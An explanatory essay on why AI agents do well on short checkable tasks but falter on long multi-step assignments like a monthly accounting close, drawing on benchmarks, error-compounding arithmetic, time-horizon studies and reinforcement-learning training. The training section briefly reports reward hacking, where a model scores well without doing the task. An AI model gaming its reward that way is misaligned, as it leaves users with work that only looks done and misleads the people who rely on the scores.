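# Why AI does well on discrete, repeatable tasks and what limits it on complex multi-step assignments

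## What separates a discrete task from a multi-step assignment

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it is given. Companies use these models to answer questions, write software and do office work. The models complete many short, well-specified tasks reliably, especially when someone can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one. They are much less dependable on assignments with many connected steps, goals that are not fully spelled out, or results that take weeks to show. Some researchers attribute this gap to small errors that add up, and others to how developers train the models or to the models' lack of local knowledge, which any newcomer to a workplace also lacks. Researchers also disagree about how fast the gap is closing.

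A discrete task has a stated goal, supplied inputs and a recognisable end, and a person or program can do it separately from the rest of the job. A multi-step assignment has many steps, with later ones depending on earlier ones, and its goals or information often emerge during the work.

Bookkeeping includes both discrete tasks and multi-step assignments. To check a supplier's invoice, a clerk compares it with the purchase order and usually with the warehouse's record of what arrived. If quantities and prices agree, the clerk approves the invoice; if they don't, the clerk sends it to someone who can resolve the difference. The work takes a few minutes. Closing the company's accounts at the end of a month takes several people days. They estimate costs for the month that haven't been billed yet (accruals), record the month's share of the wear on buildings and machines (depreciation), review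 the balance of each account, and match what companies in the same group have billed to one another. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), which describes an AI system for large firms, lists separate programs for these jobs. It also lists one that handles differences between goods received and invoices received, so an invoice that someone matched carelessly on the 9th can need attention again during the close on the 31st.

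Most of those jobs are also discrete tasks when taken one at a time. The close becomes a multi-step assignment because the jobs depend on each other. Nobody can settle the accruals without knowing which invoices the clerks have already booked, and any change in the accruals changes the profit figure and every explanation of it that managers will read.

### The line economists drew in 2003

The two examples would be classified differently under an older account. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replace workers in tasks that can be done by following explicit rules, and assist them in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. In data on the content of American jobs from 1960 to 1998, they found that computerization was associated with less labour in routine tasks.

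A programmer has to write out every instruction, so a computer can take over a task only as far as somebody can state the rule. Invoice matching has clear rules when the program only has to compare quantities and prices and allow small differences. Those rules no longer suffice when the invoice is a crooked scan that reads "parts, as discussed". The accounting close also follows rules only in part. Depreciation has a formula, but no formula settles whether the company will end up paying a bill that it disputes.

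Training on examples removed the need for a written rule. Developers show a model many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit them, and the model picks up regularities that no programmer could have listed. It can read an invoice in an unfamiliar layout or draft a tactful letter to the supplier, which would have counted as nonroutine work by the standards of 2003. The drawback is less certainty, even on routine work. A hand-written matching rule gives the same result for the same invoice every time, and an auditor can read the rule to see which cases it misses. A language model doesn't guarantee the same result, and an auditor can't read it to find the cases it misses.

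Experts have rated AI differently on whole tasks and on their parts. In July 2022 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, asked 12 computer scientists to rate AI on 13 tasks from vocational examinations, first on each task as a whole and then on its subtasks. According to Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, their average confidence that AI could do the whole task ranged from 10 to 92 percent, depending on the task. Most of them thought AI could retrieve the right term or correct a document's grammar, but fewer than five thought it could do the hardest subtasks, which included combining knowledge into a product design. These ratings predate ChatGPT by four months and are no guide to present systems.

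### Models, agents and harnesses

On its own, a language model only produces text; it cannot open a ledger or post an entry. To do such work, developers turn it into an agent, a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result before continuing. The software that runs the loop is called a harness. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* describes a cycle in which the harness assembles the instructions and sends them to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back.

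Because each result lengthens that text, the agent eventually reaches the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The harness can shorten the record by summarising it, but summaries omit details, and an agent that has lost an early decision may contradict it or leave work half done. The three short documents needed for invoice matching fit easily, but month-end work can exceed the limit. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave agents 160 accounting tasks in ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end close. A single task required 7.5 files on average, and the 16 tasks in one company together required about 73.

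Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which code written beforehand fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Invoice matching suits a workflow. The model reads the invoice, and ordinary code looks up the order, compares the two, and approves the invoice or sets it aside. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and it warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors. A monthly close falls between the two. A company could turn the checklist into code, but an unexplained difference of $4,000 may come from a mistyped digit or from a contract that nobody told the accountants about. Designers tend to use agents for work whose steps they can't specify in advance, so agents may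 look less reliable than workflows partly because they get the harder jobs.

The harness apparently causes little of the trouble on accounting tasks. Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in both a plain loop and a purpose-built harness that could hand subtasks to helper agents. The purpose-built harness raised the average score by 1.2 percentage points. They compared only two designs, so another might do better.

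### Eight properties inside the word "complex"

People who call the close complex and the invoice simple are making several claims at once.

| Property | Matching an invoice | Closing the monthly accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Minutes | Days, for several people |
| Dependent steps | Few, and each invoice stands alone | Many, with estimates feeding later totals |
| Clarity of the goal | Do the documents agree? | A fair picture of the month, which takes judgement |
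| Ease of checking | Compare the documents again | Totals can balance while entries are wrong |
| Delay of feedback | Usually days | Often months, sometimes until the annual audit |
| Background knowledge | The firm's limits on price differences | Contracts, policies, how the firm treated the item last month |
| Reversibility of mistakes | Easy before payment, hard after | Easy until somebody acts on the figures |
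| Dealings with other people | Only when something disagrees | Managers, suppliers, auditors |

Length is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide on its own. Processing a thousand invoices at five minutes each would take a clerk two weeks, yet an error in one doesn't affect the other 999. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, likewise counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

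Agents already finish some tasks that are long even by that standard. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals that a program can score, but even among these, tasks of similar length can differ in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

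Dependence between steps may be one difference, as the accounting tasks illustrate. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Benchek and colleagues had picked companies whose tasks three leading models did badly on, so these figures probably understate performance on ordinary month-end work. Among 74 failed runs by the three best models, an AI judge attributed none to tool use and between 59 and 79 percent, depending on the model, to reasoning. In seven runs, the agent worked out a correct intermediate result but later dropped or contradicted it.

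By contrast, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), an earlier test in finance, attributed poor results less to mathematical reasoning than to problems with finding the right files, following naming rules and delivering the output. The two tests used different tasks, so the contrast does not prove that agents have since learned to find files. The 2025 benchmark is more useful for its comparison of two versions of each task, one with a looser brief and one with more prescriptive instructions. Agents were generally more accurate with the prescriptive version. The underlying job stayed the same, which makes this closer to an experiment than most comparisons in the field, although a fuller brief also supplies background knowledge and saves some searching.

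A task with a clear goal can still be hard to check. One of the accounting tasks concerned a law firm that pays certain costs on behalf of clients and should record them as advances. The agent, running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, compared the account for these advances with the supporting record, found zero in both, and reported that they agreed. They did, but both left out $23,500 in fees for contract attorneys, which the firm had booked as an ordinary expense. The agent took 19 turns and used its tools 41 times without opening the document that would have settled the question.

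In a real firm, an error like that might surface months later, and by then each new month would have started from the wrong balances. This delay is a separate problem from the difficulty of checking. An auditor may need only minutes to spot the mistake, but the agent gets no chance to learn from it during the work. *YC-Bench* tests this by putting an agent in charge of a simulated startup for a year, where a poor choice of client or a growing payroll hurts the company many turns after the decision.

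Background knowledge is harder to put into a test. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less time. An accountant with five years at a firm knows which supplier always bills freight separately and who may approve what. In one of the accounting runs, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 of restricted money. Simulated companies reproduce only part of such knowledge. *WorkWorlds* (2026) observes that two earlier benchmarks of this type lack a real company's operating history and the differing views among its employees.

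The tests mostly leave out the last two properties, reversibility and other people. *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones, which includes that none involves other agents and very few punish a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, since hard software tasks are still hard without colleagues involved, but the list does limit what a high score can prove. Benchek and colleagues also left out tasks that need a human in the loop, and they acknowledge that this excludes knowing when to ask, a skill staff accountants use constantly. Discrete tasks are not always safer, either. Money paid on a forged invoice may never be recovered, while a wrong accrual can usually be corrected the next month.

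These properties tend to occur together in real work, and benchmark designers tend to leave them all out. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring biases tests towards cut-and-dried tasks. A designer who needs an answer that a program can mark will usually also state the goal, supply the documents and leave out colleagues. When an agent does well on the test but badly in the office, any of these changes could explain the difference.

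A task's label can also make a set of short questions sound like a long assignment. In a benchmark from the software vendor DualEntry, "month-end close" means 12 questions on accruals, deferrals, depreciation and reversals, according to the company's page. ERP News reported in April 2026 that AI models did much worse on this part than on classifying transactions and creating journal entries, where they exceeded 90 percent accuracy. Twelve questions are weak evidence for any conclusion. If the drop is real, days of dependent work can't have caused it, because the test included none. The accounting judgement within each question is a more likely cause.

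## Theory: how small errors add up over many steps

Suppose an assignment has *n* steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each step right with the same probability *p*, the per-step accuracy, regardless of how the earlier steps went. The agent then completes the whole assignment with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per-step accuracy, it completes a ten-step assignment about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred-step assignment only about 37 percent of the time.

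The same relation gives the number of steps an agent can complete at any chosen success rate *s*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has a 50 percent chance of finishing 69 steps and an 80 percent chance of finishing 22. At 99.9 percent accuracy, those figures rise to 693 and 223. The difference between the two agents would be hard to notice in a single step, but cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent finish tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

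The formula applies only where every step has to be right. An agent that matches 1,000 invoices at 99 percent accuracy has about a one in 23,000 chance of matching them all correctly, but nobody needs a perfect batch, and it will get about 990 right. The formula fits the monthly close better because later totals depend on earlier estimates.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. An assignment with 68 steps at 99.9 percent accuracy and one at 50 percent succeeds 47 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent success rate of 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy. A developer who sees only the overall success rate can't tell whether the agent has a small chance of error at every step or often fails at one hard step, such as resolving an unexplained difference of $4,000.

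### Noticing a mistake and redoing the step

Errors matter less when the agent catches them before later steps rely on them. Suppose the agent with 99 percent accuracy notices nine in ten of its errors and redoes the step each time. In 1,000 attempts at a step, 990 are right, nine are wrong and noticed, and one is wrong and missed. Because the agent redoes the nine it noticed, it accepts 990 right results for every wrong one. Its effective accuracy rises to 990/991, or about 99.9 percent, and the length of task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to about 687.

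If *c* is the share of errors that the agent notices, the general expression is:

effective accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Only errors that are both made and missed do lasting damage. In theory, then, cutting the share of errors an agent misses by 90 percent helps as much as cutting the number it makes by 90 percent. In practice, catching errors can matter more, because noticing an error is often easier than avoiding it. An agent can find a wrong balance by checking a bank statement, or a faulty program by running a test, without becoming more accurate at its first attempt. If such a check caught 99 errors in 100, the agent would have an even chance of finishing about 6,860 steps. Without checks, it would need to get 99.99 percent of steps right the first time to do the same.

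The check doesn't have to be especially good, either. If it also rejected one in ten correct steps, the 687 steps would fall only to about 618, since the agent merely repeats some work it had already done properly. Allowing a single retry instead of as many as the agent needs would give about 636. (Taking a vote among several attempts is another way to correct errors, with different arithmetic.)

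All of this assumes that a second attempt has an independent chance of being right. An agent that misread the firm's accounting policy will probably misread it again. The agent that checked the law firm's client advances would not have found the error by repeating its comparison, because both records left out the same fees. Redoing a step also can't undo a payment that has already left the bank. How much recovery helps therefore depends on two of the eight properties in the table, ease of checking and reversibility.

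### Must long outputs drift into error?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, applies the same formula to individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one after another. If each token has probability *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide, which includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". LeCun also called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

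The formula also assumes that once an answer goes wrong, it stays wrong. A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objected that a model reasoning in writing can write down a wrong answer, reconsider and correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but treats the assumptions as something to test by experiment, especially in systems where a verifier checks the output.

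Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1 percent of steps, as before, but has a 10 percent chance at each later step of finding and repairing the mistake. Its chance of being right at the end levels off at 10/11, or about 91 percent, as the assignment gets longer. Without recovery, that chance would fall to 50 percent after 69 steps and to 0.1 percent after 690.

That result holds when only the finished product counts, as with a program that must work on delivery. If even a few mistakes are permanent, the chance of success again declines exponentially, at a rate that depends on how often permanent mistakes occur. LeCun's formula is therefore correct for unrecoverable errors, but it doesn't show how common they are. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. On LeCun's assumptions, it makes a fatal error about once in 144,000 tokens. But it could have the same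 success rate if it made mistakes far more often and repaired nearly all of them. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't show that long outputs must drift into error.

### A half-life measured in human time

Counting steps is awkward for real work because people can divide the same job into ten steps or a thousand. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord instead measured tasks by the time a skilled person would need to complete them. Using results from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human working time in a task, regardless of how fast the agent works.

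If *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is:

success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

This formula has the same form as the law of radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. It is also equivalent to pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. In Ord's example, an agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has only a one in four chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

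METR calls the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time its 50% time horizon, and estimates an 80% horizon in the same way. If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. The agent with a one-hour half-life would therefore have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months, so Ord calculated that agents would reach 99% reliability at any given task length about four years after they reached 50%.

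Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, even though his has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The curve fitted human results less well. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict a success rate below half a percent at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the data combined people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person failed at a constant rate.

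### Testing the prediction at 80 percent

The model predicts that the 50% horizon will be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues reported ratios of 4 to 6 for the models they tested, and if the true ratio were 3.1, noise should have put some of them below it.

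Later models depart further from the prediction. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a ratio of about 10, whereas a constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also gives about 70 minutes for the most advanced model at the time it was written. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces a METR statement that gives the earlier model an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, so its ratio was also above 10.

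Some of the gap comes from how METR calculates horizons. METR fits a single curve to an agent's results on tasks of every length and reads both horizons from it, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement. According to a METR note by one of the study's main authors, an agent can even get a lower 80% horizon by doing better on very long tasks. Failures on very easy tasks also have a large effect. When METR changed only Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes, counting them all as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The ratio between them dropped from 10 to a little over 4.

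Errors in the human task times also widen the gap. For some tasks, METR has only an estimate of the time, and four in five of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. After a rough correction for these errors, the ratio for Opus 4.6 was between about 4 and 6, depending on the shape of the curve and whether METR included its published tasks. METR considers these corrections very uncertain, and the original 12-hour estimate already had a very wide margin of error. A ratio of 10 is probably too high, but the corrected values are all still above 3.1.

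### A falling failure rate, or a mixture of tasks?

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents fail less often per minute as a task goes on. He accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. The curve includes a number *k* that describes how the failure rate changes with time. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means the rate falls over time. Hamilton's values were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

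There is another explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. Some tasks may simply be harder per minute than others. Suppose that half the tasks in a test have a half-life of one hour for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Within every task the failure rate is constant. The average success rate at length *t*, in hours, is:

success rate = ½ × (1/2)^t + ½ × (1/2)^(t/100)

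Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy, and its success rate halves with every hour of task length on the hard ones and every 100 hours on the easy ones. Its average success rate falls to 80 percent at about 43 minutes and to 50 percent at 4.9 hours, a ratio of 6.8 between the two lengths. The average drops from 100 to 75 percent over the first hour of task length, but only from 49.9 to 48.7 percent between five hours and six, because by then the agent is already failing nearly all the hard tasks. The agent would seem to become steadier as it worked to anyone who looked only at the average. If success on the easy tasks halves every 1,000 hours instead, the ratio rises to about 10, the value for Opus 4.6.

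The table scales each account to a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which means half-lives of about 2.45 and 245 hours for the mixture.

| Account of failure | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, all tasks alike | 3 h 52 min | 10 min |
| Constant rates, half the tasks hard and half easy | 1 h 47 min | 4 min |
| Falling rate (Weibull, k = 0.6) | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1 h 10 min | none |

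The mixture and the falling rate agree almost exactly at 80 percent, so the 80% horizon can't show which is right. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can exactly reproduce METR's type of curve whenever the ratio of the two horizons is 4 or more. So can a mixture in which failure becomes more likely as the agent gets further into each task. Hamilton's values of *k* therefore don't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

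Repeated runs of the same task help separate the explanations. In the mixture of 1-hour and 100-hour half-lives, the agent completes 75 percent of one-hour tasks on a single run. It completes the same one-hour task twice in a row 62 percent of the time, the same rate as for a single run of a two-hour task. The rates match because, at a constant failure rate, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run, whether the task is easy or hard. If agents instead became steadier during a run, they would complete two one-hour runs in a row less often than one two-hour run.

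METR's data don't show that pattern. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. If failure rates were constant, the ordinary 50% horizon would be four times this length. Across the models in METR's data, it was only about 2.4 times as long on average, so agents repeated their successes more often than constant rates would predict. In Zhao's own tests, no model showed a falling failure rate with statistical confidence, and the five strongest models in METR's older data release showed signs of a rising one.

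That last finding is fragile. In the newer release, it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that hard tasks are as common among long tasks as among short ones. If long tasks are harder per minute, the failure rate could seem to rise even if the agent's errors weren't accumulating. To distinguish accumulating errors from harder tasks, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, which METR's tests don't do.

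### Which predictions hold

The evidence for a mixture is stronger than the evidence for any particular trend within a task. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks of about two hours are hard to explain by chance slips at a uniform rate. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs all had the same outcome in 83 percent of the cases in METR's data, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if runs were independent.

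The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Under Ord's original model, by contrast, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on 95 percent of two-minute tasks and 50 percent of half-hour ones.

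Success falls with length across METR's tasks as a group, as Ord predicted, but his fixed ratio between horizons does not hold. The 99% horizon is much less certain than his original figure of one seventieth suggested. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts it at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve does, and that the data are not enough to choose between the two. The METR note estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Ord's estimate of a four-year wait for 99% reliability depends on the same ratio, so it is no more certain. A company that needs its accounts right nearly every month can't yet use the theory to work out how long an assignment it can safely hand over.

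The pⁿ formula remains useful where someone can specify the steps, how often the agent gets each one right, and how many of its errors it catches. It doesn't cover work whose steps become clear only along the way. It also treats failures as random and holds accuracy constant, even though an early mistake may make later ones more likely. An agent that fails the same task on every run has a persistent problem, such as a missing skill or a fact it never looks for, and a shorter task or another attempt won't necessarily help.

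## Why training and memory favour short, checkable tasks

A model may lack a skill because training never gave it a chance to learn it. In pre-training, a model learns to continue text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts each task many times, and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that scored well. When a program does the scoring, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives the example of code that earns a pass if it solves a set of hidden tests.

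### How a score changes a model

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step, its software gave the model 32 questions and collected 16 answers to each. A program compared the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code against prepared tests. (The model also earned points for laying out its answer properly, which the examples here ignore.) The software then compared each score with the others in its group of 16:

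advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called its weights, to make the right answers slightly more probable and the wrong ones slightly less probable.

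DeepSeek's R1-Zero model was not shown how to solve the problems it trained on. After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

### What a task needs before a model can learn it

The model learns only from differences between scores within a group. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the probability that every attempt fails as (1 − p)ᴷ, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *K* is the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, at least one succeeds in 81 percent of groups if the model solves the task 10 percent of the time, but in only 1.6 percent of groups if it solves the task 0.1 percent of the time.

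A group in which every attempt succeeds is just as useless, so the figures are symmetrical:

| Success rate of one attempt | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures | Average attempts needed to get one such group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 16 |
| 99% | 15% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

On the hardest tasks, training may never get started. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained in the ordinary way solved only about 35 percent of a set of hard problems at least once in 16 attempts. Giving the model enough of the opening of a worked solution to bring success within reach made many of the unsolved problems learnable, but this requires having a worked solution.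 *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a training method called DAPO drops questions that produce no successful attempt.

The bottom of the table matters for long assignments, which require very high accuracy at each step. A model that already gets a step right 99 percent of the time rarely produces the failures it needs to improve further. Developers can join 69 such steps into one assignment, which the model will fail about half the time, so nearly every group of attempts will contain both successes and failures. But each attempt takes 69 times as many steps, and a failing score doesn't show which step went wrong.

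Cost also rises with the length of the work itself. An eight-hour attempt uses as much running time as 96 five-minute ones. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a developer would need about 84 hours of running time to get one useful group on a five-minute task and about 8,000 hours on an eight-hour task. Many machines can share those hours, but somebody still pays for them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, expected this to slow progress on agents that operate ordinary computer programs, since they might work for two hours before anyone could see whether they had done the job right. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most work.)

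Tasks that are easy to check can still be hard to repeat. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel asked why computer use had improved more slowly than programming, even though it is easy to see whether an order went through. He answered that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each have a copy of the same software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents testing its checkout. He acknowledged other causes, including a shortage of suitable training data and the amount of context that video takes up, so the slower progress in computer use is at best suggestive evidence that grindability matters.

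AI can practise only part of the accounting close through repeated, checkable attempts. Developers can freeze a company's books and copy them, as Benchek and colleagues did to build their test. But the copy doesn't contain a supplier's answer to a question nobody has asked yet, or the auditor's findings next spring. Patel points out that court cases, elections and new businesses may take years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun them to see what a different choice would have done.

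### One score for hundreds of actions

Even a correct score on a long attempt is hard to learn from. *VICT* (2026) notes that training often applies the same advantage to every action in an attempt. Suppose an agent finds the right contract, calculates the accrual correctly and then posts it to the wrong month. The attempt fails, and training makes the correct steps less likely along with the mistake. A lucky success reinforces any pointless steps that came before it. This is the credit assignment problem, which *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes as the difficulty of tracing one final reward to the decisions that produced it.

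Over enough attempts the noise averages out, because useful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures. But long attempts are the hardest for developers to repeat many times. Omissions are even harder to learn from. Making every action less likely would teach little to the agent that never opened the law firm's key document. To learn to open it, the agent would need to do so in another attempt in the same group and score better.

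In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimated how little information a final score provides. Late in pre-training, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token. From a pass-or-fail score, it can learn at most one bit per attempt, and only when success and failure are equally likely. Ord guessed that an agent might write a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, which would provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing. He calls these figures ceilings. One bit about whether the work succeeded may also be far more useful than many bits about the wording of an old forum comment.

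Ord's separate analysis of OpenAI's models, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, found that training typically needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from giving a finished model 100 times more computing to think with. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data are thin and that training has probably become more efficient since those models. It adds that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that no amount of extra thinking would have solved.

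The most direct remedy is to score the steps as well as the result. *SpeechGym* (2026) tried this with voice agents on simulated airline customer service. With only a pass-or-fail score, 16 percent of the groups of attempts gave the model anything to learn from. When each turn could also earn points, 99.6 percent did, because two failed attempts could still differ in how many tool calls they got right. These percentages measure how much of the training data was usable, not whether service improved. The extra points also change what the model is trained to do, since an agent can earn them for correct tool calls without getting the passenger a ticket.

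Other methods infer which steps mattered. Some compare different actions that agents took from the same situation, and others restart an attempt from an uncertain decision to test the alternatives. *Self-Credit* (2026) uses the summaries that an agent writes when its context fills up. The agent cites the turns it considers critical. The training software then checks those citations against successful and failed attempts and gives more weight to the turns that the check supports. The method outperformed the strongest competing methods on difficult search questions and research tasks.

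All of these methods still need a trustworthy score at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, calls credit assignment "largely unsolved" when the final reward is subjective or indefinitely delayed.

### Scoring work that has no answer key

A program can confirm that a balance sheet balances, but it can't easily judge whether the commentary contains what managers need to know. Developers can instead use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers to general requests. It did not use such models for mathematics and code because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained scores well without doing the task well. In a later training stage of 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used preference scores only in the last 400, again because of reward hacking.

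A rubric divides the judgement into smaller ones, such as whether the commentary names the largest change in costs and explains it. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) builds rubrics into training for tasks without a verifiable answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) has the model verify its own work and replaces pass or fail with graded scores. Both approaches allow partial credit, which helps when no attempt fully succeeds. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and a model that has misread an accounting policy may well score its own misreading highly.

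Developers are also building practice versions of office work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of companies that make environments for training AI to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He took this as a bad sign, because a model close to learning as people do wouldn't need a purpose-built simulator for each program. He also quoted a comparison with earlier expert systems, whose makers paid specialists to write down their reasoning as rules. The comparison is a little harsh, because a model trained on examples can handle cases that nobody wrote down, but it does explain why ability may arrive one type of work at a time.

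### What an agent can remember

Training normally ends before customers start using a model. Its weights then stay fixed, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so praise or correction in a conversation doesn't change them. An agent that closes a company's books in October and again in November is the same model both times. It can use what it found out in October only if it gets that information as text, in the context window or in stored notes. The article compares the model to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

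Text can work well as memory within a single session. Patel found that a model's suggestions for an essay improved after he rewrote several of its paragraphs, but the model lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended.

A summary can keep a decision but lose the reason for it. Patel reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard to find together after it summarised a session, because the summary left out the explanation. An accounting agent could make the same mistake by reversing an odd-looking accrual that somebody had approved in a message three hours earlier.

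Note files last longer than a session and are easy to keep. The agent has to pick out what will matter later, and then it needs a cue that there is something to look up. Notes work well for facts such as "This supplier bills freight separately". An accountant's sense of which managers underestimate their costs is harder to write down, and "be careful with marketing" doesn't capture much of it.

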